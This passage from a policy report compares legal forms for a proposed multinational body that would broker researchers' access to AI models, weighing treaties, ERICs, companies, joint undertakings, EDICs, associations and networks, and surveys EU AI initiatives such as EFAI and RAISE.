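About 60% of the 41 infrastructures that ESFRI counted as completed in its 2021 roadmap were ERICs, according to the European Commission's third review. *Governance and Organisation of Research Infrastructures* (Magli, Lima and Brusati, 2026) sorts European infrastructures by legal form and lists, besides ERICs, treaty organisations, limited companies in four countries, Belgian associations, and German and Dutch foundations. The eight governments in the broker example could choose one of these forms, use one of two other EU forms (the joint undertaking and the EDIC), or do without a joint legal entity.

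### Treaty organisations

Governments created CERN by signing and ratifying a convention. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, they did so under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. Eleven governments formed a provisional council in February 1952, twelve signed the convention in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The process took about two and a half years, no longer than an ERIC application takes now.

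According to Moskovko and colleagues, the founders were in a hurry because they wanted to stop physicists leaving for the United States and to keep German nuclear physicists busy with peaceful research. Other projects moved more slowly, and friction between Britain and France in the 1960s delayed the European Southern Observatory.

The SKA Observatory, which is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, is a more recent case. Governments began negotiating its convention in 2015, and seven signed it in March 2019. It came into force in January 2021, after Australia, South Africa, the United Kingdom (which hosts the head office) and enough other countries had ratified it. On the same timetable, a convention for the broker would come into force in 2032 if governments began negotiating it in 2027.

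CERN had 25 member states by mid-2025. Israel is the only one outside Europe, although the convention lets the members admit any state by unanimous vote. Together the members pay about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, in proportion to national income. Members had to stay in CERN for the first seven years. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for a European AI laboratory from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends this rule as a model for stable funding. The SKA Observatory expects to spend about €2 billion on construction and its first years of operation.

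A treaty protects secrets better than any other legal form. CERN's agreements with its host countries keep police out of its premises and archives, and the SKA Observatory has similar immunities in Britain. A developer could leave documents with such a body without worrying that a rival might obtain them through a local court. The treaty would still have to bar member governments from the files, as an ERIC's statutes would. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, so the broker's founders could not copy it unchanged.

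A treaty would also avoid the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which might make membership easier for the United States to accept. But US treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the United States never joined CERN. Instead, it contributed $531 million to CERN's largest accelerator and its detectors under a cooperation agreement. It could support the broker in the same way, whatever the broker's legal form.

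### A company backed by a convention

European XFEL operates an X-ray laser in a 3.4-kilometre tunnel near Hamburg. It is a GmbH, a German limited company, and its shareholders are mostly research institutions chosen by the participating governments. A convention between those governments commits them to funding it. Registering a GmbH takes weeks, but agreement on this one took from 2003, when Germany decided to build the laser as a European project, until November 2009, when the governments signed the convention.

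Construction cost about €1.2 billion in 2005 prices, of which Germany paid 58% and Russia 27%. Moskovko and colleagues say the difficult relationship between those two countries affected the structure of the collaboration. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the company suspended cooperation with Russian institutions, but a Russian institute remained a shareholder. CESSDA's members could remove Serbia with a two-thirds vote, whereas taking away a shareholder's shares is usually harder.

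A GmbH can have shareholders from any country, and they normally risk only what they have invested. But it has no immunity, and German law gives every shareholder the right to see its books and records. The company can refuse only if it fears the shareholder would use the information to harm it, and the other shareholders have to approve the refusal. The articles of association cannot remove this right. If the eight governments owned the broker through a GmbH, any of them could therefore ask to see a developer's files. A foundation would avoid this problem because it has no owners.

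The best argument for a company is that it can pay more than a public authority. Germany formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set up its own AI safety institute, and Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, argue for a GmbH on grounds of pay and flexibility. Their argument also applies to the broker, which would be recruiting the same engineers as the institute.

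### Joint undertakings

A joint undertaking is an EU body that the Council of the European Union sets up by regulation to run a research programme with other partners. EuroHPC, the largest in computing, buys supercomputers and gives researchers time on them. Its members are the EU, the participating countries and a few industry associations. Non-EU countries can join if they are associated with the relevant EU programmes, as the United Kingdom did in 2024. EuroHPC has a budget of around €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, about half of it from the EU.

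EuroHPC became a legal entity ten months after the Commission proposed it, and the Centre for Future Generations praises it for becoming operational in that time. But the Commission kept running EuroHPC until September 2020, because the new body was not yet ready to manage its own money. That was two years and eight months after the proposal, about as long as an ERIC application takes.

EuroHPC has also had trouble hiring. The European Court of Auditors reported that EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. EuroHPC blamed its small administration and the shortage of specialists. The Centre attributes the difficulty partly to restrictive employment rules, which it says EuroHPC imposed on itself.

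As an EU body, a joint undertaking has the EU's immunities, so it would protect the broker's files better than an ERIC. It must also follow the EU's law on public access to documents, though that law makes exceptions for trade secrets. The main problem for the broker is the Commission's role. In EuroHPC, the Commission casts the EU's half of the votes. It also enforces the AI Act, so developers would be giving their secrets to a body half controlled by their regulator.

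Letting companies join the broker as members would not help much either. In EuroHPC, industry associations advise the governing board but have no vote on it. A developer that joined the broker on those terms would gain little, and if it had a vote, researchers would have reason to doubt the broker's independence.

EuroHPC could still supply computers. In 2025 the EU began work to extend EuroHPC's remit to "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that would cost €3–5 billion each. The Council of the EU says they could be partnerships between industry, the EU and the participating countries. Researchers could use such centres to study models with published weights, but not closed models, which would stay on the developers' machines.

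### European Digital Infrastructure Consortia

The EU created the European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC) in December 2022 for shared digital projects and modelled it on the ERIC. At least three EU member states apply, the Commission approves the consortium, and the founders write its statutes, according to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*. The European Commission (2026) set up an EDIC for cybersecurity skills on 30 June and defined its legal capacity in almost the same words as the ERIC Regulation.

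That was the sixth EDIC. The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (June 2026) describes the first five, four of which had a director or were fully operational by then.

| EDIC | Commission's decision | Members in 2026 | Ready to work | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technologies (ALT-EDIC) | February 2024 | 17 EU states and Flanders | Fully operational in January 2025 | 11 |
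| Digital models of cities | February 2024 | 15 EU states | Director appointed in November 2025 | 21 |
| Blockchain services | May 2024 | 11 EU states | Director started in October 2025 | 17 |
| Digital commons, such as open-source software | October 2025 | 5 EU states | Director started in April 2026 | 5 |

The European Commission lists rapid set-up among the EDIC's advantages. The months in the table exclude the time needed to prepare and approve the application, so the first three EDICs were not especially quick to set up. The digital commons consortium was faster, perhaps because only five governments had to agree. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) reports that the consortium's assembly appointed the director unanimously.

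An EDIC's statutes can admit non-EU countries, international organisations and companies, but the EU states must hold the majority of the votes, however much the other members pay. Ukraine is a member of the fifth EDIC, which develops software for public administrations, and Norway and Moldova are observers.

France, Germany and the Netherlands could found the broker as an EDIC and then admit Canada, Japan, Norway, South Korea and the United Kingdom. If all members had equal votes, the three EU states would hold only three of the eight. If each EU state had two votes and the others one, the EU states would have a majority of six to five. Japan would then have half as many votes as France, although it would pay more under the earlier budget. An ERIC would be fairer to the non-EU members, because its required majority includes the votes of associated countries.

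The EDIC has an advantage over the ERIC for secret testing because its purpose is to carry out digital projects, and it has no duty to give researchers across Europe effective access. The broker would instead have to show that it served the EU's digital targets, which might be an odd reason for Canada to fund it. The EU's list of eligible projects includes common data infrastructure and leaves room for others, so the Commission could probably accept a broker if it wanted to.

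### Associations under national law

PRACE, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe, did work quite similar to the broker's. Members from some twenty countries founded it in Brussels in April 2010 as an international non-profit association under Belgian law. It awarded computing time on supercomputers that it did not own. Researchers applied, reviewers judged the science, and the machines' owners ran the approved projects. France, Germany, Italy and Spain each promised computing time worth €100 million for the first years.

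The supercomputers PRACE allocated time on belonged to public institutions whose governments wanted it to succeed. AI developers have less reason to let an outside body choose who uses their models. Such a body can also become dependent on resources it doesn't control. PRACE lost most of its original role once EuroHPC started buying supercomputers and allocating time on them itself.

Founding a Belgian association of this kind requires statutes, a notary and a royal decree, so it can take months instead of years. People, universities, companies and public bodies of any nationality can join. Members normally owe only their fees, and they can resign under the statutes. The association can sign contracts, hire staff and rent secure rooms.

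It has no immunity and no automatic exemption from VAT. Its guarantees are also weaker than an ERIC's, because the members can change most of the statutes without asking the Commission. If the broker's statutes promised researchers that no developer could veto their articles, the members could later vote to drop the promise. The contracts with researchers would have to repeat the promise to protect at least the projects already under way.

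### Networks held together by memoranda

The international network of AI safety institutes started quickly. Governments announced in Seoul in May 2024 that they intended to form it, and the institutes first met in San Francisco that November. The governments did not create a joint legal entity, so each pays for its own institute, applies its own secrecy rules and can stop cooperating at any time.

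Countries can also make bilateral agreements. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that the French and German governments signed a deal in July 2026 under which their institutes will cooperate. Such deals suit joint tests and staff exchanges, which require little more than trust between the two institutes.

Networks in which the partners govern themselves without a central organisation suit a broker less well. According to research discussed by Magli and colleagues, they work best when there are few partners with similar aims, and less well when the task requires skills the partners lack. A broker would need contract lawyers, security staff and reviewers, and such a network has no central organisation to employ them or to sign contracts for all the partners. If ten institutes each wanted terms with five developers, they would need 50 contracts,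 while a broker could sign five with the developers and ten with the institutes.

### The forms side by side

| Form and example | Founding time | Non-EU members | Companies as members | Protection of secrets | Who is liable | Funding | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC (CESSDA) | Usually 2–3 years | Yes, but EU and associated countries hold the majority | No | No immunity | The ERIC; members usually up to their contributions | Members' fees, some grants | Six months' notice after four years |
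| Treaty organisation (CERN, SKA Observatory) | 2½ years for CERN, over 5 for SKA | Yes, as equals | No | Immunity for premises and files | The organisation, largely immune from lawsuits | Members' contributions | At CERN, not in the first seven years |
| Company with a convention (European XFEL) | Over 6 years | Yes | Possible in law | No immunity; shareholders can inspect records | The company | Shareholders, backed by governments | Transfer of shares |
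| Joint undertaking (EuroHPC) | 10 months to exist, 32 to run itself | Associated countries | Through industry associations | EU immunities, with a duty to disclose some documents | The joint undertaking | EU, countries and industry | By notice |
| EDIC (ALT-EDIC) | 5–21 months after the Commission's decision | If the statutes allow; EU states hold the majority | If the statutes allow | No immunity | Set in the statutes | Members and EU grants | Set in the statutes |
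| Association (PRACE) | Months | Yes | Yes | No immunity | The association | Fees and grants | By resignation |
| Network (AI safety institutes) | 6 months | Yes | No | Each country's own rules | Each institute | National budgets | At any time |

The founding times aren't all measured from the same point, so small differences mean little. Of the forms compared, only the treaty organisation and the joint undertaking have immunity. Both have serious drawbacks for the broker, because a treaty takes a long time to negotiate and a joint undertaking gives the Commission a large share of the votes. An association could sign its first contract soonest. Without a legal duty on developers, a slower form is worth the wait only if its protection would persuade them to sign.

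### Plans for shared AI institutions

Most proposals for a European AI institution are for a laboratory that would develop models. The best known is a "CERN for AI", which nobody has founded. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations asked for €35 billion over three years for such a laboratory, and in a later blueprint it allocated about €25 billion of that to data centres.

The blueprint includes a legal comparison by The Good Lobby, a non-profit, which recommended a joint undertaking. The Centre wanted a form that could pay competitive salaries, take money from industry, sell products and include non-EU countries. It rejected a treaty because negotiations would take too long. It gave no separate reason for rejecting the ERIC, but the limit on an ERIC's commercial activities would be enough to rule it out for a laboratory that planned to license its models.

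The broker has different needs, since it would sell little and would have to stay independent of industry. The blueprint's two levels of membership would still be useful. Full members of the laboratory would vote and have access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive projects. A broker could offer countries the same two levels if it were a treaty organisation, but an ERIC's duty of open access would make this harder.

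The EU's own plans have been smaller. France, Germany and the Commission announced a non-profit frontier AI laboratory in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in January, in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, that it would start in late March. In February, Bertuzzi reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the founders had still not settled the laboratory's funding, location or leadership.

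The Commission and seven founding EU states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the laboratory on 2 December 2026 as the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners, including the chip company AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The countries plan to add 100 million hours of computing on specialised chips each year. The laboratory will be an EDIC, and the Commission has promised to speed up its approval. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations, about a year later than planned.

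The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*, written before EFAI's launch, welcomed the plan but warned that the cost of developing a frontier model was rising 3.5 times a year. It cited an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could afford to train one. EFAI has a little over €1 billion for its first phase, in addition to computing resources. It is therefore unlikely to match the leading companies' models by the same methods, and the Élysée says it will work on approaches beyond today's language models. Researchers who want to know how the most widely used models behave would still need access to those models.

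On the earlier assumptions, the broker's deeper projects would need two million chip-hours a year, 2% of the computing the countries plan to give EFAI. If these projects studied models with published weights, a similarly small share of public computing would cover all of them.

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, has moved faster because less had to be set up. The Commission launched it in November 2025 as a "virtual institute" that uses money from existing EU programmes to pool researchers, computing and data. It was still in its pilot phase in August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting an academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* leaves the long-term governance to be worked out for the next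 EU budget, for 2028 to 2034.

One part of RAISE resembles the broker. In October 2026 it began collecting pledges from companies and foundations, and these pledges can include access to advanced AI models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) names Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia among the first donors. The aim is to help scientists use AI in their own fields, so a chemist might get free use of a model. No donor has an obvious reason to offer the access a researcher would need to show that the same model was unsafe.

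Critics of the EU's plans disagree about what is missing. Science|Business' opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that they fall far short of CERN, which brings people, money and equipment together in one place. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* warns that without a clear focus RAISE could end up as "everything and nothing at once", and calls for an independent institution with a central hub and research programmes across Europe. The EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors had favoured a more decentralised institute, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*.

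Concentrating people in one place makes more sense for a laboratory than for a broker, because people who train a large model together benefit from working in one building. A linguist in Athens and a security researcher in Seoul who study different models need the same contract terms, which a small office could negotiate, but they do not need to meet.

### Starting with an association

Governments can start with one legal form and change to another later. CESSDA was a Norwegian company before it became an ERIC, and Magli and colleagues list three other infrastructures that used companies first: the European Spallation Source, Instruct and Infrafrontier. The SKA project had a British company from 2011 until the treaty organisation took over in 2021. In each case the company could hire staff and sign contracts while governments were still negotiating.

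The broker could begin as an association in Brussels or as a Dutch foundation. In an association, each of the eight countries could be a voting member, unlike in CESSDA's company. Research councils or national AI institutes could join on their governments' behalf.

A pilot of ten deeper projects would cost €1.5 million in computing under the earlier assumptions. Six staff would add €0.72 million, and lawyers, insurance and security audits perhaps another €0.3 million. The total would be about €2.5 million a year, or roughly €315,000 for each country. If the developers refused to sign, the members could close the association without having spent years on an ERIC application.

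The conversion needs planning from the start because an ERIC would be a new legal entity, and the association's contracts would not automatically pass to it. Without a clause allowing the transfer, each developer could demand better terms on the day of the change, when a refusal would harm the broker most. The first contracts should therefore let the association transfer them to a successor on the same terms, including the ban on publication vetoes. Researchers whose projects ran past the changeover would need the same assurance.

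Governments might also lose their motive to found anything more permanent once an association was working, so the broker's founders could limit the association to five years, renewable by vote. If the Commission took three years to decide on an ERIC application, the governments would have two years to see whether developers kept their promises before they had to apply.
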